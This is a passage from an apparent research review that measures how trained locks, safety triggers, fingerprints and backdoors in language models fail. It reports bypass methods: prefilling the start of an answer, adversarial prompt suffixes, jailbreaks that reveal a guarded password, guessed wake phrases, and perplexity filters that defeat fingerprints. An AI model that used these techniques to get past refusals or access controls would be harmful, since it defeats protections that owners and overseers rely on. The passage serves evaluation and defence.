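Qi and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to train on the missing situation. They wrote 256 safety recovery examples, each with a harmful question, the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. Half the time the harmful part was empty, and otherwise it ran for between 1 and 100 tokens. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general ability. The table shows how often the chat version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful content under prefilling:

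| Tokens supplied | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Retraining made the model only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

All these prefills were within the range covered by the training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer ones. They fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful questions at length, then used the first part of its answers as prefills for other models. Several models that refused almost every AdvBench question when asked directly refused fewer than 10% after a prefill of 25 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted better than most, refused fewer than 25% after 100 tokens.

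Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma 2 9B given the kind of recovery training Qi and colleagues used. After 500 tokens of harmful text, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of questions, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. The training clearly helps well beyond 100 tokens, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse reliably at any point in a response. They looked for a refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed cases where the model changed the subject or took longer to stop.

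A newer method makes refusals last longer without any recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses direct preference optimisation, the same kind of training as the lock. The method sorts training pairs by difficulty, and a pair counts as easy if the untrained model's reply is already closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages from easy to hard, and harder pairs enter gradually within each stage. After each stage, the loss starts measuring change from a new frozen copy of the current model.

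They started from models whose refusals had been stripped out, so that all the safety would come from their own training. The table shows how often each model gave harmful content after the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | No safety training | Standard training | Staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
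| Llama 3 8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

The medical lock's 45.73% is within the range for standard training. This might be expected, since both use the same method, although the questions and models differ.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how much training lowered the probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop in log-probability was 3.3 with standard training, which makes a typical token about 27 times less probable, and 9.0 with staged training, which makes it about 8,000 times less probable. Standard training does make the later tokens less probable, but often not by enough to stop the answer.

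Both parts of the method seem to matter. Qwen3 8B failed 43.0% of the time when training kept the stages and new frozen copies but used random order within each stage, and 44.6% when it kept the gradual ordering but used a single frozen copy throughout. Replacing the frozen copy also lets the model move further from its starting point, so some of the gain may come from stronger training overall rather than from the order of the examples.

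Another defence is to check the answer while the model is writing it. *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025) trains the model to classify requests explicitly as safe or unsafe, and to repeat the judgement during generation, with less than 20% overhead. Zhang and colleagues leave the weights unchanged. At intervals, they insert the marker that normally begins an assistant's turn, and a simple classifier reads the model's internal activity at that point and stops the answer if it detects harm. This kept the refusal rate close to 100% even after 2,500 tokens of harmful text.

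None of these experiments involved a lock. Recovery examples could probably be adapted by following a partial medical answer with a refusal whenever the key is missing. Zhang and colleagues' classifier would be harder to reuse because it detects harm, and advice on sensitive teeth is harmless. It would instead need to detect whether the user was entitled to the answer.

### Accidental failures and deliberate attacks

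The direct rate measures what happens when people without the key simply ask. For the medical lock, it suggests that a member of the public who asks a question like those in the test will almost always get a refusal. It is of very little use for someone who can choose how the answer begins, where the prefill rate is the relevant one.

The two rates can be combined if one knows how many users are attackers. Suppose that 1% of unauthorised medical questions come with a prefilled opening and the rest are plain. The overall bypass rate would be

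$$0.99 \times 0.27\% + 0.01 \times 45.73\% \approx 0.72\%$$

That is still low, but the prefilled 1% would account for nearly two-thirds of the leaks. An owner could accept this lock if they are worried about occasional slips, but not if people would work to obtain what it protects.

The distinction hardly matters for the author lock, because it answered 66.94% of unauthorised questions in the direct test, without any attack. But a bypass means only that the model gave an answer, and this model's answers may not reveal much. Even with the key, Li and Kim's locked model often made up facts about the restricted authors. It got 42.5% of the questions about them right, compared with 87.5% for a model that had learned the same facts without a lock.

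The safety trigger was designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning, and Li and Kim acknowledge that it isn't meant to stop other attacks, so the prefill result doesn't contradict the original claim about it. But the customer it guards against has already uploaded harmful examples, and would presumably try prefilling next if the service allowed it.

Li and Kim's secret fingerprint prompts already include the start of the answer, so the ordinary test resembles a prefill test that favours the behaviour. Someone who copies the model and runs it as a service could make every answer start with words of the copyist's choosing. Li and Kim did not test whether the fingerprint would still work in that case.

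### Models that notice inserted text

Some recent models can tell that they didn't write the opening of an answer, which complicates prefill tests. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* using harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They avoided harmful topics because a model that breaks off a harmful answer may be refusing, whether or not it has noticed the prefill.

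They kept only the questions on which a model gave the same preference across seven phrasings. Then they inserted text that argued for the other option as the model's reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of its answer, or as an earlier turn in the conversation. They separately recorded whether the model said, when asked afterwards, that the text wasn't its own, and whether it returned to its usual preference.

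Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the inserted passages, depending on where they appeared, and never classified its own text as inserted. When the inserted text was reasoning, the model returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time. Four of the eight models in this experiment detected insertions more accurately than chance.

Whether a model noticed the inserted text was largely separate from whether it drifted back to its own preference, with a correlation of only 0.08 across models. When given a prefilled start to its answer, Opus 4.5 recognised the insertion but went along with it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its own preference without recognising the insertion. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether models noticed, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected whether they drifted back.

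A model has no separate record of which tokens it generated. A prefilled opening therefore gives it the same input, and the same probabilities for what comes next, as an identical opening it wrote itself. It can detect an insertion only if the text is unlike its own or the software has left traces. In another of the study's experiments, evaluation software had added hidden tags to some messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a clue.

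For a lock, drifting back means returning to a refusal, which lowers the bypass rate under prefilling. Whether this makes the rate misleading depends on what it is used for. An attacker's opening is also inserted text, so if the model resists it, the lock has worked. But the rate would underestimate how often the model would keep complying on the rare occasions when it began to comply without prefilling, since those openings would be in its usual style. It would also be too low for an attacker who imitates that style, if the model's resistance depends on noticing that the text was inserted. The weak link between noticing and drifting back suggests that the underestimate for such attackers may be small.

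The model recognising that it hadn't written the opening is unlikely to explain Li and Kim's results, because they used Llama 2 7B, a much older and weaker model. Anyone repeating the test on a current model should probably try several openings, including some in the model's own style. It would also help to ask the model afterwards whether it wrote the opening, since models seldom mention this unprompted. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues simply asked models to continue an altered conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever objected that the earlier text wasn't theirs.

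### Who can still prefill an answer?

Prefilling began as an ordinary feature. A developer ended the request with a partial answer, and Claude continued from there. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping preambles, enforcing a data format or keeping a character consistent in role-play.

Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from newer models. According to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software company Agno, Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept prefills, whether through Anthropic or through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Anthropic's current documentation still describes the feature but says that models that don't support it return an error.

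According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 also reject a request if someone has edited an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn.

Other hosted models still allow prefilling. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found 22 that accepted it through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Providers can't block prefilling on open-weight models, because anyone can download these models and run them independently. A 2026 study by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine found that open-weight models are widely vulnerable to prefilling.

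A company that offers a locked model only through its own service can block prefills, which rules out the simplest way to reach the 45.73% rate. But users can also influence the opening through the prompt. Qi and colleagues describe attacks that search for text to add to the question that makes an agreeing opening as probable as possible. One such attack succeeded on 36.5% of HEx-PHI questions against the original chat version of Llama 2 7B, and on 18.4% after recovery training. In the formula above, such an attack raises *q*, whereas prefilling sets it to 1. If the added text raised the medical lock's *q* from 0.59% to 50% and left *c* unchanged, the bypass rate would be about 23% without prefilling.

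## Can both rates be lowered at once?

Both rates fall when a change helps the model distinguish cases that call for the behaviour from cases that don't. If a change only makes the model more or less inclined to show the behaviour, one rate falls and the other rises. Adding public training examples to Li and Kim's medical lock reduced wrongful refusals but let through more of the restricted answers, whereas longer triggers have lowered both rates.

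### More public examples for the medical lock

The medical lock wrongly refused about 9% of the questions it should have answered. To see whether more public data would help, Li and Kim kept the 7,320 restricted questions and trained the lock with one, two and three times as many general instructions. They published only precision and recall, but the recovery formula converts these into the two error rates:

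| Public examples per restricted one | Precision | Recall | Wrongful refusals (MAR) | Restricted answers without the key (BPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 90.8% | 9.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 92.7% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 97.9% | 93.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |

The last column assumes that three-quarters of the test questions should be answered. This share fits the accuracy published for the original lock, whose precision and recall match the first row. But Li and Kim call the test set "balanced", which could mean that half the questions should be refused. In that case the bypass rate would end at about 2% instead of 6%. It would still have risen about twentyfold, because changing the assumed share multiplies all three rates by the same factor.

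Li and Kim acknowledge the trade-off but say that precision drops only "slightly". That drop of two percentage points means many more leaks, because precision compares leaks with all the answers the model gives, and most of those are legitimate. In a test set of about 2,930 questions, wrongful refusals would fall from about 202 to 141, but leaks would rise from 2 to 44. Accuracy would still rise from 93.0% to 93.7%, so an owner who tracked only accuracy would think the lock had improved.

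The likely cause is the mix of training examples. By Li and Kim's description, a quarter of the original examples called for a refusal, but only an eighth did after they tripled the number of public questions. They suggest that seeing more normal cases helps the model find the boundary between public and restricted questions but also softens it.

### Triggers of one to five words

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* measured both errors for triggers of one to five words, all of which had to appear somewhere in the request. For the bypass rate, it used 1,000 requests that contained the trigger. These are the results for Qwen 7B, with the bypass rate averaged over three subject areas:

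| Words in the trigger | Misactivation rate | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The other two models in the study, with 12 and 20 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. Misactivation fell because an ordinary request may contain one of the words by chance but will rarely contain all five. The bypass rate probably fell because each extra word gives the model more evidence that the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues' safety trigger likewise became more reliable as its random string grew longer.

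This was an easy test of misactivation because it used ordinary requests. A request containing four words of a five-word trigger might still activate the behaviour, as happened when Yang and colleagues used only part of their trigger sentence.

### Moving the boundary or separating the cases

A simple model shows why the two experiments had different results. Suppose the language model gives each prompt a score for how strongly it calls for the behaviour, and shows the behaviour whenever the score exceeds a threshold. Prompts that meet the activation condition tend to score higher than those that don't, but the two groups' scores overlap. Raising the threshold reduces misactivation and increases bypass, and lowering it does the opposite. Both rates can fall together only if the two groups' scores overlap less.

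If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the error rates give the distance between the groups in standard deviations:

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{MAR}) + \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{BPR})$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations from its centre. For Qwen 7B, *d* rises from about 3.9 with a one-word trigger to 5.2 with a five-word one. For the medical lock, *d* falls from about 4.1 to 3.1 when the number of public examples doubles, and stays at 3.1 when it triples.

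Going from two to three times as many public examples therefore looks like a pure shift of the threshold. The first doubling seems to have done more harm than a pure shift, which would have raised the bypass rate to only about 0.4% while cutting wrongful refusals to 7.3%. The actual bypass rate rose to 5.1%, possibly because a general collection includes some health questions, which would teach the model that such questions need no key. This calculation is rough, since real scores may not follow bell curves and the original lock's bypass rate is based on only about two leaks.

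Threshold shifts also appear in models that follow a written rule instead of a trained one. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a secret and a password and told them to reveal the secret only to users who supplied the password. They wrote 500 scenarios, each with one request that included the password and one that didn't. They then repeated the test with a jailbreak containing an instruction to fulfil every request and a claim that no password was needed.

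In the table, a bypass means the model revealed the secret or the password to someone who hadn't supplied the password. A misactivation means someone with the right password did not get a proper answer.

| Model | MAR, plain request | MAR, jailbreak | BPR, plain request | BPR, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 62.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% | 27.2% | 0.6% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2% | 4.2% | 0% | 59.6% |
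| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

With the same jailbreak, GPT-4o refused far more users who had the password, while Llama 3 8B gave the secret to far more users who didn't have it. Sam and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained its models to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept both error rates below 5%, so a low rate of one error doesn't require a high rate of the other on this task.

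Longer training can increase misactivation without reducing bypass. Li and Kim's fingerprint already worked on all eight secret prompts after three passes through the training data, so there was no bypass left to remove. They also trained versions for five and eight passes, and had all three versions write 2,000 texts each from an empty prompt. The number of texts containing the secret reply rose only from 14 to 16 and then 18, which could be chance. But the reply's total appearances rose from 17 to 52 and then 59, which makes it easier for a stranger to notice.

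### Rare keys and what they cost

A rare wake phrase can make a model harder to unlock by guessing without making it harder for authorised users to unlock. *Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer only when a question begins with a wake phrase such as "Hey! SylphicMind!". About 90% of the training questions included the phrase and were paired with a proper answer. The rest lacked the phrase and were paired with the reply "Sorry, I don't know."

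They compared different wake words, including dictionary words and invented ones. With the right word the models answered nearly every question, and without one they answered almost none. The difference appeared when Su and colleagues tried wrong words. The table shows the share of questions that two of the locks answered:

| Wrong word | Key "Vivid" | Key "SylphicMind" |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in meaning | 99.8–100% for "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" | 99.8% for "EtherealMind", 0.2% for "AiryIntellect" and "SpiritConsciousness" |
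| Unrelated | 17.3% for "Echo", 33.1% for "Spark" | 0% for both |
| Random characters | 3.5% | 0% |

An invented key was much safer, although the wrong key "EtherealMind" also opened that lock, perhaps because it ends in "Mind", as the real key does. So two locks with almost the same bypass rate when people supply no key can have very different rates when people guess.

Fingerprints can also improve on both rates. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Driven Injection*, built secret prompts that mix words from several languages. When they put these prompts inside a question with a cultural reference, instead of a plain question in the main language, the success rate rose from 97.9% to 100% and accidental activation fell from 0.3% to zero. These are averages across 12 languages, and only Hindi and Portuguese contributed to the gain in success.

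*CTCC* (2025) reports a fingerprint whose trigger is a relationship between separate turns of a conversation. The fingerprint activated on every valid trigger and on none of 5,000 ordinary prompts. On the same test, the older instructional fingerprint misactivated on 2.4% of prompts, and another earlier method on up to 10%.

But an unusual trigger can be easy to filter out. Cui and colleagues measured perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Garbled fingerprints averaged 1,302, against 89 for ordinary instructions and 96 for their own mixed-language prompts. Someone who copied the model could block every request with a very high perplexity. The owner of a garbled fingerprint would then get no secret reply, and the ownership check would fail every time, even though the bypass rate measured on the model itself would still be zero.

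Fingerprint owners can also reduce both errors by using several secret prompts and requiring only some of them to work. Suppose a copied model fails to give the secret reply to each prompt 10% of the time, and an unrelated model gives it 10% of the time. An owner who tries ten prompts and claims the model if at least five succeed would miss about 0.015% of copies and wrongly claim about 0.16% of unrelated models. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that ten fingerprints gave a good balance between the two errors.

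The calculation assumes that the prompts fail independently, which would be false if a filter blocked all of them. This approach also can't improve a lock, because a lock has to allow or block each question as it arrives, and a single leak is enough to reveal the answer.

### Behaviour density and decision complexity

Li and Kim use two features to explain why fingerprints outlast locks and, more generally, which mechanisms fail and how. The first, behaviour density, is sparse for one fixed reply and clustered for a broad class of replies. The second, decision complexity, ranges from simple recall to several judgements.

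| Mechanism | Density | Complexity | MAR, direct | BPR, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | One fixed reply | Recall | 0.7–100%, depending on the prompt | 0% |
| Safety trigger | Broad class | One judgement | Not reported | 5.45% |
| Medical lock | Broad class | Two judgements | 9.23% | 0.27% |
| Author lock | Broad class | Two judgements | 14.5% | 66.94% |

One summary table in the paper's appendix swaps the labels of the lock and the safety trigger, but the placement here matches the main text and Li and Kim's conference slides.

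On this account, a sparse behaviour based on recall is easy to learn, but prompts similar to its trigger can set it off by mistake. A clustered behaviour that depends on judgements is easier to bypass because it overlaps more with the model's normal output. The fingerprint fits this account well, since it always responded to its trigger but often misfired on similar prompts.

The direct bypass rates fit less well. The medical lock is supposed to be riskier than the safety trigger, but its rate was about one-twentieth as high. The two locks are in the same category, yet of the three clustered behaviours, the medical lock had the lowest rate and the author lock the highest. The author lock's restricted and public questions look much more alike than the medical lock's, which makes the distinction harder to learn, and neither axis measures this similarity.

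It is also unclear how to count the judgements a trigger requires. Li and Kim say that the safety trigger requires the model to judge only whether the secret text is present. But the provider adds that text to every request, including harmless ones that the model should answer, so the model also has to judge whether the request is harmful. This second judgement may be easier than the lock's task because the model's original safety training already covered it. If so, prior training matters as well as the number of judgements.

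Comparing three mechanisms that differ in so many ways can't establish this account. The only sparse mechanism is also the only one based on recall, so the comparison can't separate the effect of density from the effect of complexity. Studies that vary one property at a time or test the missing combinations provide better evidence.

Wen and colleagues' results support the idea about density, since the same trigger was much less reliable for brand promotion than for a fixed phrase. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) gives evidence against it. It spreads a fingerprint across a whole domain, the model's answers in French, and reports that this fingerprint is more robust than fixed replies and has no abnormal false positives. However, it uses 1,000 questions to detect the fingerprint, so a weak signal in each answer can still add up to a clear result.

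The evidence on complexity is also mixed. Su and colleagues' lock applies to every question, so the model only has to check for the wake phrase. On a collection of medical conversations, six open models answered every question that had the phrase and at most 0.55% of those that didn't. Both error rates were close to zero, even though refusals made up only a tenth of the training examples.

But Liu and colleagues' original medical lock, which requires two judgements, also refused no legitimate questions and leaked less than 1% of restricted answers. A single judgement doesn't guarantee success either. GPT-4o mini, which Su and colleagues trained through OpenAI's service, answered 19.45% of the medical questions asked without the phrase. Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter backdoor gives a fixed reply that depends on a judgement about meaning, a combination missing from the other examples,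 and it had almost no errors of either kind.

Sam and colleagues came closer to varying complexity alone by requiring two to ten passwords in a fixed order. In the unauthorised attempts, only one password was wrong, sometimes by a slight misspelling. Most models got worse at refusing these attempts as the number of passwords grew, though Gemini 2.5 Flash remained accurate. Each extra password also added a turn to the conversation, so the longer conversations may have caused the decline, rather than the extra checks.

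Complexity may make failures more likely, but it seems to matter less than how easily the model can tell the two kinds of case apart. A lock that depends on two easy judgements can keep both error rates low. The author lock made many errors of both kinds because one of its judgements is hard.

### Taking one decision away from the model

A service that already knows who its customers are doesn't need the model to check a password. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) locks features such as mathematics or database queries for customers who haven't paid for them. The service looks up the customer's permissions and attaches an adapter for each locked feature, which makes the model refuse requests that need that feature. The model still has to recognise what a request is about, but there is no password to guess or share.

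When the service attaches several adapters at once, their effects can add up until the model refuses everything, as in early tests where it answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". He et al. therefore cap the combined strength of the adapters at a chosen fraction of the strongest single one. A higher cap makes the model refuse locked features more reliably but risks blocking unlocked ones too. With three features locked on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, a cap of 0.8 blocked all three completely and didn't lower the score on the unlocked one.

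They compared this with a password lock on the same model. When they locked only mathematics, both methods reduced the mathematics score to zero. When they locked database queries too, the adapters still kept that score at zero, but the password-locked model scored 0.35 without the password, close to the original model's 0.40. They think that training the password-locked model to refuse one feature made it forget what it had learned about another.

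The adapters also resisted jailbreaks much better. The strongest attack on the mathematics lock succeeded 95% of the time against the password and 5% against the adapter. We can't attribute the whole improvement to moving the access check outside the model, because He and colleagues also trained the adapters to withstand deliberate disturbances to the model's internal activity.

Li and Kim accept that conventional access controls can give stronger guarantees than a trained trigger, but say that developers may still choose triggers for being cheaper or easier to deploy. Access controls outside the model also don't solve the problem of overlapping topics. When He and colleagues locked general knowledge on a Llama model, its score on mathematics, which was supposed to stay available, fell from 0.28 to 0.22. The general-knowledge questions include some mathematics, so the adapter had learned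 to refuse mathematics questions too.

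## How far can the published rates be trusted?

Li and Kim give each error rate as a single percentage without a margin of error, whether it comes from 2,000 texts or eight prompts. The largest differences, such as the effect of prefilling on the medical lock, are far too big to be due to chance, but some of the smaller ones could be. Even a precise rate may depend on how the researchers trained one particular model and scored its answers.

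### Margins of error

A test uses only some of the prompts that could have been tried, so its result depends partly on luck. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The intervals below follow from the published counts, or from counts that match the published percentages:

| Result | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint, new random strings (Level 5) | 8 of 8 | 100% | 63–100% |
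| Fingerprint, ordinary instruction as the secret (Level 3) | 57 of 112 | 50.9% | 41–60% |
| Fingerprint, empty prompt, Li and Kim | 14 of 2,000 | 0.7% | 0.4–1.2% |
| Fingerprint, empty prompt, Xu and colleagues | 1 of 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.001–0.3% |
| Medical lock bypassed, direct test | 2 of about 730 | 0.27% | 0.03–1.0% |
| Medical lock bypassed, prefill test | about 334 of 730 | 45.73% | 42–49% |

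The first interval's lower end is 63% because, if that were the true rate for new strings, all eight would still produce the reply 2.5% of the time (0.63⁸ ≈ 0.025). Adding the eight strings at Level 6, which also all produced the reply, raises the lower end to 79%. The test is small, but it shows that gibberish works better than ordinary instructions. If both worked equally well, a gap as large as the one between Levels 3 and 5 would occur less than 1% of the time.

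Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap between Li and Kim's 14 texts and the single text in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. Two models with the same true rate would differ this much about once in 1,000 comparisons. The gap is even clearer for Mistral 7B, with 18 texts in Li and Kim's test and none in the original.

But this only rules out chance variation in the texts the models wrote. The two teams also used different training data, which could have affected the rate.

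### Does a lower training loss cause more misactivation?

Li and Kim argue that the more closely a model fits its fingerprint training data, the more often it gives the secret reply by accident. Their evidence comes from the three versions trained for different numbers of passes, with 2,000 texts from each:

| Passes through the data | Training loss | Texts with the reply | Total appearances | Appearances per affected text |
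|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 14 (0.7%) | 17 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 16 (0.8%) | 52 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 18 (0.9%) | 59 | 3.3 |

The rise from 14 to 18 texts is very weak evidence. If all three versions had the same true rate, a trend at least this steep, up or down, would appear in about half of such experiments. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 0.7% and 0.9% would require about 31,000 texts from each model.

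The total number of appearances rises much more sharply, but appearances aren't independent. A model that has written "hedgehog" once may well write it again in the same text, so a few repetitive texts could account for most of the increase. The totals suggest that longer training makes the model repeat the reply more within a text, not necessarily that it makes the reply appear in more texts.

They also conflict with the statement in Li and Kim's main text that the phrase appeared three or four times in each affected response. That description fits the two models with longer training, but the average was 1.2 for the model with the 0.7% rate.

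Each row seems to come from a single training run, so another run with the same settings might have given a different result. The same problem affects the safety trigger's rates under different training settings, which correspond to between 34 and 88 harmful answers out of 265 questions when the data includes a competing trigger. The choice of questions can't explain a spread that wide, but without repeated runs it's unclear how much of it comes from the settings.

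The 5.45% rate without a competing trigger fits 15 answers out of 275 questions, so the later tests seem to be missing ten questions, which is too few to explain the increase.

### When a test finds no failures

Zero failures in a test doesn't mean a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably plausible:

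$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a behaviour never appears in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The three models that never wrote "hedgehog" in Xu and colleagues' 2,000 texts could therefore have true rates of up to 0.15%. A fingerprint that never activates on 112 near-miss prompts could still misactivate on up to 2.7% of such prompts. For Liu and colleagues' 30 wrong keys, the limit is 10%. Each limit applies only to prompts like those in the test.

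Even a rate below these limits can matter in a widely used service, since 0.15% of a million prompts is 1,500. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a much smaller test. Their method uses the probability of the behaviour on each test prompt instead of a count of failures. A count treats a prompt with a 10% chance of failure the same as one with a one-in-a-billion chance if neither happens to fail.

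They then extrapolate from the ten prompts with the highest scores. If *pₙ* is the highest probability expected among *n* prompts, the forecast assumes that

$$-\log p_n \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* come from fitting the ten highest scores. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and *k* is 0.1. Going to a million prompts halves the logarithm, because 1,000 to the power −0.1 is about 0.5. The riskiest prompt's chance would then rise from 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, to about 10⁻³, or one in 1,000.

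The forecast relies on only ten prompts, so it is sensitive to which prompts were in the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that the method also needs access to the distribution of inputs after deployment and a probability of harm for every test query. The paper proposes an efficient way to estimate that probability, which is to steer the model towards the harmful behaviour so that samples contain it more often, then use importance sampling to weight the samples and correct for the steering.

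For a fixed reply such as "hedgehog", a tester with access to the model's weights could directly calculate the probability that the answer begins with it. But a forecast for ordinary traffic would not apply to someone searching for the fingerprint, because their prompts come from a different distribution.

### Choosing tokens and scoring answers

Li and Kim say they used deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, for all six levels of the fingerprint test. That can't be right for the empty prompt, because the model would write the same text 2,000 times and the rate could only be 0% or 100%. They must have sampled at random, but they don't give the temperature, which controls how random the choice is.

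Xu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. At temperature *T*, a token's probability *pᵢ* becomes

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If a token has a probability of 1% at a temperature of 1 and there is only one alternative, lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduces its probability to 0.14%. If Li and Kim sampled at a temperature of 1, the difference in temperature alone might account for much of the gap between 0.7% and 0.05%.

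Random sampling can also raise or lower the bypass rate. After further training on Dolly, Xu and colleagues' fingerprinted Llama 2 7B responded to every secret prompt when it chose the most probable tokens, but failed about 9% of the time over ten rounds of random sampling. For the Amber model trained on Alpaca-GPT4, random sampling lowered the failure rate from 25% to 12.5%. Someone who tests a copied model through an online service may be unable to control how it samples.

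Scoring is simple for a fingerprint, because a program can look for an exact string. It is harder for a lock, because Li and Kim sort every reply as either a refusal or a detailed answer, and some replies are both. One of the safe examples they print for the safety trigger declines to explain how to exploit tax loopholes, then lists four lawful ways to reduce a company's tax bill. That is a good reply to the tax question, but if a model with a medical lock apologised and then gave medical advice, the lock would have failed. A scorer that looks only for an apology would still count that reply as a refusal.

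A judge model can read the whole reply, but it makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it mistakes a share *f* of refusals for answers and a share *m* of answers for refusals. The measured rate is then

$$\text{measured BPR} = (1-m)\,\text{BPR} + f\,(1-\text{BPR})$$

With *f* at 1%, a perfect lock would appear to leak 1% of the time, nearly four times the medical lock's published rate in the direct test. Scorer errors affect the prefill result much less. Even with *f* at 1% and *m* at 10%, a measured rate of 45.73% would mean a true rate of about 50%. Very low rates can therefore be trusted only if people have checked the scorer by hand, and the few apparent failures are usually quick to read.

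### A fragile lock or an imperfect replication?

Most of Li and Kim's results come from Llama 2 7B or its chat version, both released in 2023. They also tested the fingerprint on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the safety trigger on Llama 3.1 8B. The lock already worked poorly on Llama 2, so they didn't try it on another model.

They had the original code for the fingerprint and the safety trigger. For the lock, they say that no official code was public and that they rebuilt it from the written description, although Liu and colleagues' paper names a GitHub page for the code. The rebuilt lock did worse than the original on nearly every score:

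| Llama 2 7B | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical lock, Liu and colleagues | 99.70% | 99.50% | 100% |
| Medical lock, Li and Kim | 93.0% | 99.89% | 90.76% |
| Author lock, Liu and colleagues | 96.09% | 98.26% | 97.43% |
| Author lock, Li and Kim | 67.4% | 96.81% | 67.92% |

The medical lock's precision is the exception. Li and Kim's version withheld answers from people without the key at least as well, and almost all of its extra errors were refusals of legitimate questions.

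The method itself may be fragile. A developer who built a lock from the published description would be in the same position as Li and Kim and might get the same result. Small changes in training settings also had a large effect on the safety trigger, and a lock could well be equally sensitive.

It is also plausible that the replication was imperfect, because only the mechanism that Li and Kim rebuilt from scratch fell well short of the original results. The two mechanisms for which they had code performed much as originally reported. The safety trigger failed on 15 of 275 questions in their test and on 10 in the original, a difference that chance easily explains.

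The tests also used different public questions. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions unrelated to medicine, while Li and Kim held back part of the Alpaca collection. If some Alpaca questions touch on health, the locked model might refuse them, and Li and Kim would count each refusal as an error. The mix of questions in the original test is also unclear. Its description implies about 1,460 restricted questions and 1,000 public ones, but the published scores imply two restricted questions for every public one.

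The evidence for a faulty replication is strongest for the author lock. Li and Kim's version often made up restricted facts even with the key, whereas Liu and colleagues' model reproduced almost as much of the reference answers with the lock and key (0.933) as without a lock (0.947). Li and Kim's error rates also don't match their own accuracy figures. For both reasons, the 66.94% bypass rate is a poor guide to the original author lock.

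The medical lock's weakness under prefilling is more likely to carry over to the original, because the original uses the same kind of training and models with ordinary safety training fail in the same way. Liu and colleagues tested wrong keys but not prefilled answers, so their nearly perfect scores don't contradict this. Running the original models on Li and Kim's questions, with and without prefilling, would settle much of the disagreement.

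### Testing a model with an unknown trigger

To measure either rate, a tester has to know which prompts meet the activation condition. The developer who planted the behaviour knows this, but a company that suspects a backdoor in a model it downloaded has to find the trigger first.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It works in four steps:

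1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects the output under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often repeat training examples they have memorised, including ones that contain the trigger.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the output.
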